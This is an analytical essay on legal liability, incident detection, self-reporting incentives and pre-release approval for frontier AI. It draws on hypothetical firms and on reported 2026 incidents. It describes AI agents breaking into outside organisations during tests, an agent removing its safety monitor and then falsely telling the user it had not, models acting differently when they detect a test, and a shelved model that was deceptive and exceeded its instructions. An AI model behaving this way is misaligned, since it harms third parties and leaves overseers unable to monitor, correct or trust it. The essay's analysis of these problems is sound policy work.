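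Nobody can separate the effect of the legal threat from the other pressures on OpenAI. The September pause began nine days before LASST sued, so no lawsuit over the breach caused it, but the company had already heard from 15 attorneys general. On 28 September, Florida asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further, and by mid-November at least eight states were suing the company over harm to chatbot users. OpenAI's staff also had reason to be alarmed by what their models had done.

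Five months is also too short a time to conclude that no penalty will come. Cruise's federal fine took almost a year, and Merck's criminal fine took more than seven years. The breaches are a poor test of severe punishment anyway, because in July SB 53's small fine was the only penalty in force that was specific to frontier AI.

The harm was small, which probably made it easier for OpenAI to confess. Hugging Face lost some code and data, kept running and forgave OpenAI. A developer whose agents destroyed billions of dollars of other people's property would have far more to lose by admitting it, and its victims would be much less forgiving. Officials would also face more pressure to act quickly. The conduct of two companies after minor breaches is therefore weak evidence about how either would behave after a catastrophe.

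## AI failures that are hard to see or trace

Hugging Face noticed the July break-in within days but could not at first identify whose agents were responsible. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into did not notice. The sanction probability *p* therefore depends on several steps, and a case can fail at any of them.

### From failure to proof

Before a firm can be punished for an AI failure, the failure has to leave a record, such as a log or an altered file. Somebody has to notice the harm and recognise that AI caused it. Investigators then have to trace it to one model and one firm. Finally, the victim or the state has to prove that the model caused the harm and, under negligence rules, that the firm was careless.

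Suppose a failure of Heron has an 80% chance of leaving a record and, if it does, chances of 60%, 70%, 60% and 50% of passing the next four steps in turn. Multiplying the five figures gives a *p* of about 10%. Aldgate therefore escapes punishment about nine times in ten, even though each step has at least a 50% chance of success, and the *h*/*p* rule would require a penalty of about ten times the harm. Strengthening a weak step helps more than strengthening a strong one by the same amount. Raising the chance of proof from 50% to 60% lifts *p* to 12%, while raising the chance of a record from 80% to 90% lifts it only to 11%. If any step has no chance of success, *p* is zero and the size of the fine doesn't matter.

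Public databases of AI incidents miss cases in much the same way. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel in which the biases at each stage multiply. A fatal driverless-car crash is likely to be recorded, because it is dramatic and a regulator investigates it. The paper's hypothetical example of a case that would be missed is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

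When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and a similar OECD monitor held 9,218. Both rely mainly on news reports, and their sources probably overlap a good deal. The OECD monitor can count one incident several times because its software treats articles published more than four days apart as separate events. Neither total measures how often AI fails, since more incidents could mean worse systems, more users or more reporters.

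A company's public documents may not show what an AI failure cost or how the company responded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to American investors. When a company had disclosed nothing relevant, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had not reported the cost. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which draws on 9,705 news articles, finds that companies usually record fixes, retraining and changes to monitoring in unpublished internal documents.

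### Four kinds of failure

The table applies the five steps to four kinds of failure. The percentages are invented, but they show at which step each kind is most likely to drop out.

| Step | Criminal hides the tool | Small errors over many users | Agent misconduct inside a developer | Flaw that stays hidden under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure leaves a record | 90% | 70% | 90% | 80% |
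| Somebody notices | 90% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Somebody recognises AI as the cause | 30% | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Investigators trace it to one firm | 30% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Somebody proves fault or causation | 40% | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Sanction probability | 3% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |
| Penalty needed, as a multiple of the harm | 34 | 160 | 10 | 12 |

**Misuse.** People notice when a criminal empties their bank accounts, but they have little reason to suspect AI. The best evidence may be the criminal's requests to the model, which are stored on the developer's computers, where nobody thinks to look. If the developer published the model's weights, the criminal can run the model privately, and the developer has no record of the requests. van der Merwe and colleagues add that several companies, including firms that adapted the model and internet services that carried the attack, may stand between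 the developer and the harm, and each can blame another.

**Small errors.** Suppose 100 million people ask Heron about their medicines in a year, and its answers injure one in 50,000. That is 2,000 injured people, but few doctors would see more than one of them, and most would blame the medicine or the patient. As with Vioxx's heart attacks, the harm would show up only in a comparison between users and non-users. Even if the victims knew the cause, many would have losses too small to be worth a lawsuit.

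Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that anyone could report, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to use the AI Incident Database to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users. They estimated two cases in 2024 and at least 10,014 in 2025. Most of the increase almost certainly comes from three entries that each described a broad pattern. One of these was based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users, and outsiders could not have assembled the company's figures from lawsuits and news stories.

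Failures by agents running inside a developer usually leave records, but only the developer can read them, and there may be too many to read. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said it will take months to review petabytes of agent logs, and that it has been notifying dozens of outside organisations. Anthropic's first scan of its test records missed one of the four incidents it eventually disclosed. Transluce, an independent laboratory, used public traces to show that agents had been probing outside data providers for weaknesses as early as March 2026, and possibly in November 2025. A government may also have to wait for the company to tell it about a failure, as Australia's did for three months after the Medicare breach.

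An agent's own account of its work is not reliable evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI assigned an agent to move a program to a new system. The agent removed the program's link to a safety monitor and then told the user that it hadn't, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the removal might be a harmless kind of over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. An investigator who relied on the agent's report would have found nothing wrong. Later that month METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

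Tests can miss flaws because some models behave differently when circumstances suggest a test. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an evaluation in which a Gemini model's written reasoning raised the possibility of a test in 12 of 20 runs, though they caution that the effect on its behaviour is unclear. Tests can also leave out the situation that causes the problem. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, quotes a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had missed.

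Flaws that don't show up in testing make it harder to prove a case against a developer, who can show a court its clean test results as evidence of reasonable care. Strict liability would make that defence useless, but the victim would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which is hard if the model behaves well whenever an expert tries to reproduce the failure. Careless training can also hide evidence of misbehaviour. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an experiment in which researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to misbehave. The model kept misbehaving, but its reasoning no longer revealed the plan.

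### Why a firm might stay silent

A company that reports its own failure saves regulators from having to detect it and trace it to the company. Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out when a company will do so. If it reports, it is sure to pay a penalty *r*. If it stays silent, it pays a larger penalty *s* only if the authorities find out, which happens with probability *p*. The company therefore reports only if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*. For example, if *s* is $100 million and *p* is 20%, silence costs $20 million on average, so the company will stay silent if the penalty for a reported incident is more than $20 million.

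Setting *r* equal to *p* × *s* doesn't weaken deterrence. Here *r* is the penalty for a firm that reports itself, *p* is the chance of catching a firm that doesn't, and *s* is the penalty if it is caught. A firm deciding whether to take a risk expects to pay the same amount whether or not it would report. The state also saves money, since it has to investigate only the firms that haven't reported. It can't stop investigating those firms, because then no firm would have a reason to report and pay *r*.

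The discount for reporting is smaller than it looks when the penalty for silence follows the *h*/*p* rule, because a firm that reports still pays for the whole harm. If Aldgate causes a $50 billion accident and *p* is 40%, it should owe $50 billion if it reports and $125 billion if it stays silent and is caught. The incentive to report weakens when the firm cannot pay the larger penalty. If Aldgate is worth only $50 billion, it will not report unless the state asks for $20 billion or less, because its expected loss from silence is 40% of $50 billion.

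American law is far from these figures. Suppose a Heron agent does $50 million of damage to companies that can't trace the attack, and Aldgate has a 20% chance of exposure if it says nothing. Reporting would lead the victims to Aldgate and cost it $50 million. Silence would cost it $10.2 million on average, even if SB 53 required a report and the state added its maximum fine of $1 million. Reporting would be cheaper only if the fine for silence exceeded $200 million. Punitive damages for the concealment could make up part of the difference. The threat of losing a permit could too, though it did not stop Cruise from omitting the dragging from its first reports.

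Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, found another problem with how the United States punishes companies for their employees' crimes. Under the traditional rule, a company is liable even if it tried to prevent the crime, discovered it and told the authorities, so looking for wrongdoing raises its chance of punishment. Suppose Aldgate suspects an incident, and reviewing its logs would raise the chance of exposure from 20% to 60%. If the penalty is $100 million, the review raises the expected penalty from $20 million to $60 million. If the review costs $5 million, Aldgate gains from doing it and reporting the result only if the penalty after reporting is below $15 million.

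Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that companies should stay liable for wrongdoing but pay much less if they look for it, report it and cooperate. The federal sentencing guidelines adopted this idea, but she shows that they reduced penalties too little. The reductions were smallest for large companies whose managers were involved, the cases the government finds hardest to detect alone. Crimes at publicly held companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before, which suggests that companies did not uncover them any sooner. From 1999, federal prosecutors offered a stronger incentive by often declining to charge companies that cooperated.

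Very heavy penalties can also discourage a firm from looking for problems. Hamdani and Klement argue that a professional firm threatened with destruction, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, may monitor its own people less. But lighter penalties can weaken deterrence too. In a model described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?*, senior executives are deterred least when their company gets a moderate discount, and more when the discount is smaller or larger.

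### Protected reports in aviation

American aviation has protected people who report their own mistakes since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report a safety problem to NASA, which removes the names and publishes what it learns. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, may not use these reports for enforcement or ask NASA for anything that would identify the people involved.

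Someone who broke a rule can avoid the penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, they must have sent a report within 10 days, and the FAA must not have found them in violation in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. Pilots therefore have good reason to report near-collisions they cause, but the program doesn't protect them if they cause a collision.

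That boundary would suit frontier AI, where the state needs to hear about failed containment before anyone outside gets hurt. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake, but a report about hundreds of agents escaping from a hacking test would point to one of a handful of companies. An AI scheme would therefore have to rely mainly on waiving the penalty. It would also need to preserve victims' claims, or a developer could avoid a lawsuit by filing a report.

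### Logs, audits, whistleblowers and evaluators inside firms

A waiver helps only if the firm knows about the failure and thinks it might be caught if it stays silent. Suppose required logs raise the chance of a record from 80% to 95% and of proof from 50% to 70%, and outside evaluators raise the chance that somebody notices from 60% to 80%. The sanction probability in the first example then rises from 10% to 22%, and the penalty needed falls from ten times the harm to about four and a half times. If a silent firm must pay $100 million when caught, the state could raise the maximum fine for firms that report from $10 million to $22 million without making silence cheaper on average.

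Logs come first, because auditors and investigators need a record of what happened. A draft of Europe's code of practice asked developers to report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable", according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Without good logs, developers may not be able to reconstruct much of it. Since agents sometimes misreport their own actions, the developer has to store the logs where the agents can't change them.

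A developer has mixed motives for keeping good logs, because the logs could help or hurt its defence in court. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that thorough records reduce a careful company's exposure to lawsuits. They also cite a 1932 American case in which a court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying a working radio receiver. Most owners didn't carry one, but the court reasoned that a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. A court could reason the same way about a developer that kept no logs. But a victim has to identify the developer before a court can consider the missing logs, so a legal duty to keep logs would work better, with missing logs counting against the developer.

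Audits can check that the logs exist and that developers reported the incidents in them to the authorities. Kierans and colleagues cite aviation software, where standards require documentation throughout a program's life and regulators can inspect that documentation. Illinois's yearly audit could do something similar for AI developers, although an annual check will mostly find old failures.

Whistleblowers can report only failures that someone in the company has noticed, and they help most when staff know about a danger and their managers don't act on it. OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the July escape, and an employee who thought the tests should stop could have alerted the state. But the protections in California and Illinois cover only staff who work on catastrophic risk, so an engineer on another team who finds a disabled monitor may not be protected.

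Evaluators working inside a firm can look for those failures and measure how often they occur. The UK government's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. Unlike a collection of news stories, a count like that gives a failure rate, in this case about 8% of runs under the test conditions.

These arrangements are weak because the company usually decides who gets in and what they see. OpenAI gave Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, more than a thousand unredacted transcripts for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, far more than California says it got by subpoena. An evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to be gentle, so the law would have to guarantee access and the right to publish. If evaluators also had to pass everything they saw to prosecutors, staff would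 probably tell them less. Aviation avoids that problem by having NASA, which can't punish anyone, collect safety reports.

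## Harms too rare to learn from and too large to pay for

Better logs and outside evaluators expose failures that have already happened, but a regulator that waits for incidents learns very little about failures that have yet to occur. A long record without such a failure is weaker evidence of safety than most people expect.

Suppose Heron completes a million test runs without a dangerous failure. If the chance of failure on each run is *u*, the chance of a million clean runs is (1 − *u*)^1,000,000, which falls to 5% when *u* is about 3 in a million. The upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, is therefore about 3 in a million. In general, *n* trials without a failure put the bound near 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. If customers then use Heron a billion times, a failure rate of 3 in a million, which the tests did not rule out, would cause about 3,000 failures.

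The bound is the highest rate that the evidence leaves plausible, and the true rate may be zero. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, treating the bound as an estimate can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how hard the researchers looked whenever a record shows no harm. For example, Anthropic's hacking tests seemed to have harmed nobody until the company reviewed its records in July 2026.

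The rule requires an even longer record for accidents that one company might have once in a century. Aldgate would need about 150 years without an accident to show that its yearly risk was below 2%. If a regulator were 50% confident that Aldgate has the containment system from the earlier example, which cuts the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, ten years without an accident would raise that confidence to just under 53%.

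### How a clean record goes out of date

The best-known example comes from self-driving cars. In a 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They would need to go 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are so much more common that a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars were as safe on injuries.

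Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, but it still reports no separate result for deaths because it considers the distance too short for a statistically significant one. The 275-million-mile requirement assumes that nobody dies, and one death would raise it to about 435 million miles.

The calculation also assumes that every mile is an independent trial of the same car under the same conditions. Waymo's total covers many versions of its software, and *Certified Control* (2021) argues that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence gathered before it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly argues that because engineers can't explain how machine-learning software reaches its decisions, they probably can't use an old version's record to support a claim about a new one. Waymo responds that it evaluates each new release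 separately before using it, and that the pooled mileage measures the overall effect of its service.

It is sometimes possible to be confident about rare failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) responds to the RAND figures by proposing to combine road miles with other evidence, such as formal proofs about a separate safety monitor. Engineers who start with good reason to trust a system need fewer miles to confirm that it is safe. But that evidence has to come from examining the system, and a regulator that only waits for incidents doesn't collect it.

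The assumptions fit frontier models even less well than they fit cars. A developer may replace its best model every few months, and the new model can do things the old one couldn't. Test runs are often not independent either. If Aldgate's million runs consist of 1,000 prompts repeated 1,000 times each, they are strong evidence about those prompts, but by the rule of three, as many as 3 in every 1,000 untried prompts could still be dangerous. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random. They keep trying until one works, then reuse and share it.

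The forecast also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. For *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), researchers collected 9,000 answers from each model to 90 prompts. Gemma failed to refuse in 14% of its answers but almost never wrote gibberish, while GPT-OSS wrote gibberish in 6%. Multiplying either rate by the expected number of queries gives a forecast of failures, so a tester who counts gibberish will get a different forecast from one who doesn't.

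Testers can learn more from a clean record by measuring how close each test came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a model refusing a dangerous request today may comply on the thousandth attempt. They estimate each test query's chance of success, then track how the highest chance grows with the number of queries. Suppose the best of 100 queries works 0.03% of the time and the best of 1,000 works 1.8% of the time. The natural logarithm of the chance has halved, from about −8 to −4. Their method assumes it halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the best of 10,000 should work about 14% of the time and the best of 100,000 about 37%.

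Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Using 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. The method improves on counting failures and could warn a developer before release. But it assumes that real users send the same kinds of query as the testers and that attackers don't adapt. It also needs a harmful behaviour that testers can define and provoke, so it can't forecast kinds of accident that nobody has thought of.

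### A firm can lose only what it has

Waiting for an incident is less of a problem if the threat of punishment makes firms careful beforehand, but that threat weakens once the harm exceeds what a firm can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that a firm under strict liability treats any liability larger than its assets as equal to its assets. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear power plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

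In the earlier example, Aldgate faces a 40% chance of sanction, and it buys the system that halves its 2% yearly risk only if it stands to lose at least $75 billion. The threat of a penalty therefore works only if a court can seize that much from Aldgate, however large a penalty the law sets.

Now suppose the accident would do $5 trillion of harm, as a severe pandemic might. Halving the risk would be worth $50 billion a year to society. The table shows the most Aldgate would spend to halve it.

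| What Aldgate can lose | Most it would spend each year to halve the risk | Share of what the precaution is worth |
|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $300 million | 0.6% |
| $100 billion | $400 million | 0.8% |
| $500 billion | $2 billion | 4% |
| $1 trillion | $4 billion | 8% |
| $4 trillion | $16 billion | 32% |

A larger fine doesn't change any of these figures. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish a firm that may escape a lawsuit from one that can't pay. A chance of escape reduces the expected penalty by a percentage, and a court can make up for that with a bigger penalty, as the *h*/*p* rule does. But a firm can't pay more than its assets, whatever multiplier the court applies. Even if punishment were certain, a firm with $100 billion would spend only $1 billion a year on a precaution worth $50 billion.

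The ceiling can also remove a company's financial reason to make a disaster smaller. Suppose Aldgate has $100 billion and could install a shutdown system that would limit a worm's damage to $500 billion instead of $5 trillion. Aldgate would lose everything in either case, so the system would save it nothing. It might still pay for measures that make the accident less likely, but limiting the damage would save it money only if the remaining harm fell below $100 billion.

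As Shavell's utility illustrates, a firm may also start an activity that it should avoid altogether. Suppose Heron's successor would earn Aldgate $1 billion a year and carry a 2% yearly risk of the $5 trillion accident. The expected harm to everyone else is $100 billion a year. Aldgate has only $100 billion to lose and a 40% chance of being punished if the accident happens, so it expects to lose $800 million a year and builds the model.

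A negligence rule helps somewhat, because a careful firm owes nothing. Under it, Aldgate would buy the containment system even if it had only $37.5 billion to lose. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this advantage can disappear if a careless firm can escape liability by proving that the accident would have happened anyway. Aldgate's threshold then returns to $75 billion. Either way, the rule does little about the largest harms. If reasonable care against the $5 trillion accident costs $10 billion a year, a firm with $100 billion to lose would rather be careless, since its expected liability is at most $800 million a year.

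Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, qualify Shavell's result. Money spent on safety is money that a court can't seize later, so a firm that would lose everything in an accident gets a discount on precautions and may spend too much on them. The discount equals the chance that the firm will have to pay. For Aldgate that is at most 0.8%, so a dollar of precaution effectively costs about 99 cents, and the effect is too small to matter.

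### Owners and managers who lose less than the firm

The people who decide how much to spend on safety usually have less to lose than the company does. Because of limited liability, shareholders can lose only the value of their shares. Companies can use subsidiaries to get the same protection from their own creditors. If Aldgate ran its dangerous tests in a subsidiary with $1 billion of assets, and courts respected the separation, the containment system would save the group only $4 million a year. Shavell suggests making parent companies pay when they control what a subsidiary does. He also considers safety regulation, criminal penalties, compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements, and finds drawbacks in each.

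The harm may arrive years after the decision that caused it. An executive who approves a careless test, sells shares and leaves may have little at stake by the time a stolen copy of the model does damage. Boards can delay or reclaim bonuses, but they can recover only what they paid.

A large enough catastrophe could also lower the sanction probability, although in ordinary accidents more harm usually raises it because more people investigate. All the calculations above assume that working courts can hear millions of claims, that investigators still have the records, and that somebody will buy the firm's assets for a fair price. A pandemic or a long failure of the power grid might undermine all three assumptions.

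### Deepwater Horizon and the nuclear cap

The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows how severe punishment can be when the firm has enough money. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. American law limited an offshore operator's liability for damages to $75 million beyond the cost of the clean-up, unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. BP, which operated the well, waived the limit under heavy political pressure and set aside $20 billion for claims. In 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter and other crimes and to pay $4 billion. After a judge found it grossly negligent, it settled with the federal government and five states for $20.8 billion, with payments running into the 2030s. By 2018 BP estimated its total cost at about $65 billion.

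BP could pay for the Deepwater Horizon spill because it was one of the world's largest companies and could sell oil fields that had kept their value. It was also clear whose well was leaking. Transocean, which owned the rig, asked a court to limit its liability to about $27 million, and later paid $1.4 billion to settle federal charges.

The threat of a large bill did not prevent the Deepwater Horizon spill, though it may have prevented others. BP had already paid fines over a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery that killed 15 people. After the spill, the government suspended deep-water drilling for several months, then required companies to show that they could contain a blowout before it gave them a permit. Congress kept the liability limit, which is still below $200 million after inflation adjustments.

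The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident. Under the act, each large reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the country's reactor operators must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, this comes to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide what to do about the rest. As Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does nothing to limit the harm an accident can do.

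Japan put no limit on its nuclear operators' liability, but this made little difference after the 2011 accident at Fukushima. In 2023 the government estimated that compensation and decontamination would cost about 15 trillion yen, or roughly $100 billion, six times the American pool. The plant's owner, TEPCO, could not pay, so the state financed the claims and took control of the company in 2012.

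The United States regulates nuclear safety directly instead of relying on the threat of lawsuits. Operators need a licence before they run a reactor, government inspectors work at every plant, and the regulator can order a shutdown. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar bargain could persuade AI developers to accept federal certification and document their safety work in return for a limit on liability. The certification would have to ensure safety almost by itself, because if a cap limited Aldgate's loss to $16 billion, the containment system would save it only $64 million a year.

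### Reputation, prison and personal danger

Damage to a company's reputation makes punishment more likely, but it doesn't raise the most a company can lose. Defenders of lenient entry can point out that a disaster would drive away customers, staff and investors long before a trial, and nobody would need to prove causation in court. OpenAI paused its most valuable research in September 2026 with no judgment against it. But reputation is part of what a company is worth, so losing it can't cost Aldgate more than everything it has. If any catastrophe were certain to ruin Aldgate, the company would spend up to 1% of its value each year on halving the risk, which is $1 billion for a company worth $100 billion.

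As frontier developers grow richer, they can pay larger penalties. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is worth trillions. The richest developers could now pay for a $50 billion accident, so a well-enforced penalty could make them careful. That doesn't hold for harms of trillions of dollars or for smaller developers.

Victims also can't count on collecting a company's full value. BP's oil was worth almost as much after the spill as before, but much of an AI company's value rests on the profits investors expect. A catastrophe that made governments shut down its models could destroy most of that value. Its owners would still have had reason to fear that loss beforehand, but little would be left to seize.

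A company can't serve a prison sentence for its managers, so the threat of prison isn't limited by what the company can pay. But prosecutors still have to prove a case against a particular person. Prosecutors charged two BP supervisors on the Deepwater Horizon with manslaughter, then dropped those charges, and nobody went to prison for the disaster. Japanese courts acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence. Responsibility in a large company is often spread across so many decisions that no single person clearly committed a crime. A law that makes senior managers answer for a specific duty, such as telling the regulator the truth, would be easier to enforce.

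The people who build frontier models could also die in a catastrophe that their models cause. No fine could match that threat, and it exists without a regulator. The threat should make developers most careful about disasters that would spare nobody, and less careful about a regional blackout or an epidemic from which they could shelter. Developers who think the danger is negligible will ignore it. Those who take it seriously may expect a rival to run the same risk next month if they hold back, in which case they would give up a great deal by stopping and be only slightly safer.

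## What checks before release can and cannot show

A penalty can't make a developer careful about harm far larger than the developer is worth. A check that stops a dangerous model before anyone tests or sells it avoids that problem, because there is no loss for the developer to pay for. But the check works only if the evidence it relies on shows how the model will behave.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for checks before release in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that a model may have dangerous abilities its developer did not expect, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. They wanted a risk assessment before each release and scrutiny by outside experts, and considered requiring a licence. The results would decide whether the developer could release the model freely, with safeguards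 or not at all. Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which would have had to follow the rules. The paper concedes that its definition of frontier AI is too imprecise to use in regulation.

### What a developer would have to show, and when

Checks on Heron before release would begin with capability evaluations, which measure what the model can do, such as whether it can write a working worm. Testers often switch off the safeguards for these evaluations so that they don't mistake a refusal for an inability. In a safeguard test, they leave the safeguards on and try to get past them.

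Aldgate would use the results to build a safety case for each step it wants to take. It might argue that Heron can't help anyone make a biological weapon because it failed every relevant test. If Heron passed those tests, Aldgate would have to argue instead that its safeguards had held against skilled attackers and that its monitoring would catch any attacks that got through. Outside experts would then look for gaps in the argument, and whoever has the authority would permit or refuse the next step.

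| Next step | What Aldgate would need to show |
|---|---|
| Start or continue training | The model can't get out, and thieves can't get its weights |
| Test it for hacking with the safeguards off | The test environment will hold |
| Let staff and internal agents use it | It follows instructions, and monitoring would catch it if it didn't |
| Sell access to customers | The safeguards resist misuse, and Aldgate can withdraw the model |
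| Publish the weights | The model is acceptably safe even after someone removes its safeguards |

The early rows matter because testing can do harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the July breach began in the company's own evaluations. A check only at release would therefore have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

A laboratory that finds a model too dangerous to release still has the model, and somebody could steal it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complications that make it hard to match the standards of aviation or nuclear power. *Why we should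 regulate AI before development*, from the European think tank CFG, goes further and argues that governments should decide which systems are too risky to build.

### Why approval works for medicines

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's veto over what the firm does next. Each part strengthens the other. The FDA can insist on well-run trials because a company can't sell the drug without its permission. A drug company also earns most from its newest products, so it has reason to keep the regulator's trust for future submissions. The same incentive would probably work on Aldgate, because it has to keep replacing its best model.

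Several conditions make checks before release possible for drugs. The FDA can identify the product, which is a molecule, and the company behind it. Researchers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and how to measure it. Companies register their trials, so the FDA knows about them. Doctors and insurers make it hard to sell an unapproved drug widely, and there are few enough companies for the FDA to supervise.

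The FDA struggles to enforce duties that come after approval, when it has already given up its veto. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run further studies.

### Where frontier AI fits badly

Defining the product is harder for AI than for drugs. A molecule stays the same after approval, but customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools. CFG describes research in which a few harmful examples, and as little as $200, were enough to remove a model's safeguards. If every change needed a new approval, Aldgate would be applying constantly, but if few did, the Heron in use might be very different from the one the regulator approved. The regulator would also learn less from experience, because thousands of patients take the same molecule, while a report about one version of Heron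 may not apply to the next.

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks with known probabilities from events that people can list but can't assign probabilities to. Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI may involve events of the second kind, as well as harms that nobody has imagined. They compare AI testing with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

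A model that fails its checks before release can still do harm if a thief copies and runs it, whereas a failed drug that is never sold harms nobody. Harm from AI can also cross borders more easily than harm from a drug, so a developer in a country with weak rules can undo the benefit of strict rules elsewhere.

One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it. The seller's choices affect the risk, but the seller may lack the expertise and inside information to test the model properly. The developers themselves get little supervision. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and there is no comparable workforce for AI.

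Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre owners could detect it, and few companies can afford it. They suggest that governments could learn from lighter rules first, much as American drug law took decades to reach full approval. They acknowledge that this plan is weak against the worst harms, which could leave society in a position that is hard to escape. Incident-triggered enforcement has the same weakness, since it too would have to learn some of its lessons from a disaster.

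### How well tests predict behaviour

A regulator usually learns more when a model fails a test than when it passes. If Heron writes a working worm during testing, Aldgate knows that Heron can write one. If Heron doesn't, it may still be able to, because the testers may have prompted it poorly or it may have behaved differently after recognising the test.

Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), models read a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

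Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its user. Covert behaviour fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the model acted covertly less often if it was aware of being tested and more often if it was not. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the test.

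This is good evidence that a clean result can mislead, but it comes from constructed scenarios and doesn't show how much worse a model behaves in ordinary use. The cases from 2026 are more direct evidence, but there are few of them. Limited internal use of one OpenAI model revealed misbehaviour that the company's tests had missed, and the Hugging Face breach revealed a danger that the hacking tests were not designed to measure. Both problems were found before release, but only because somebody was using or testing the model with real access.

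### The model that OpenAI shelved

In at least one case, tests found a problem and stopped a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

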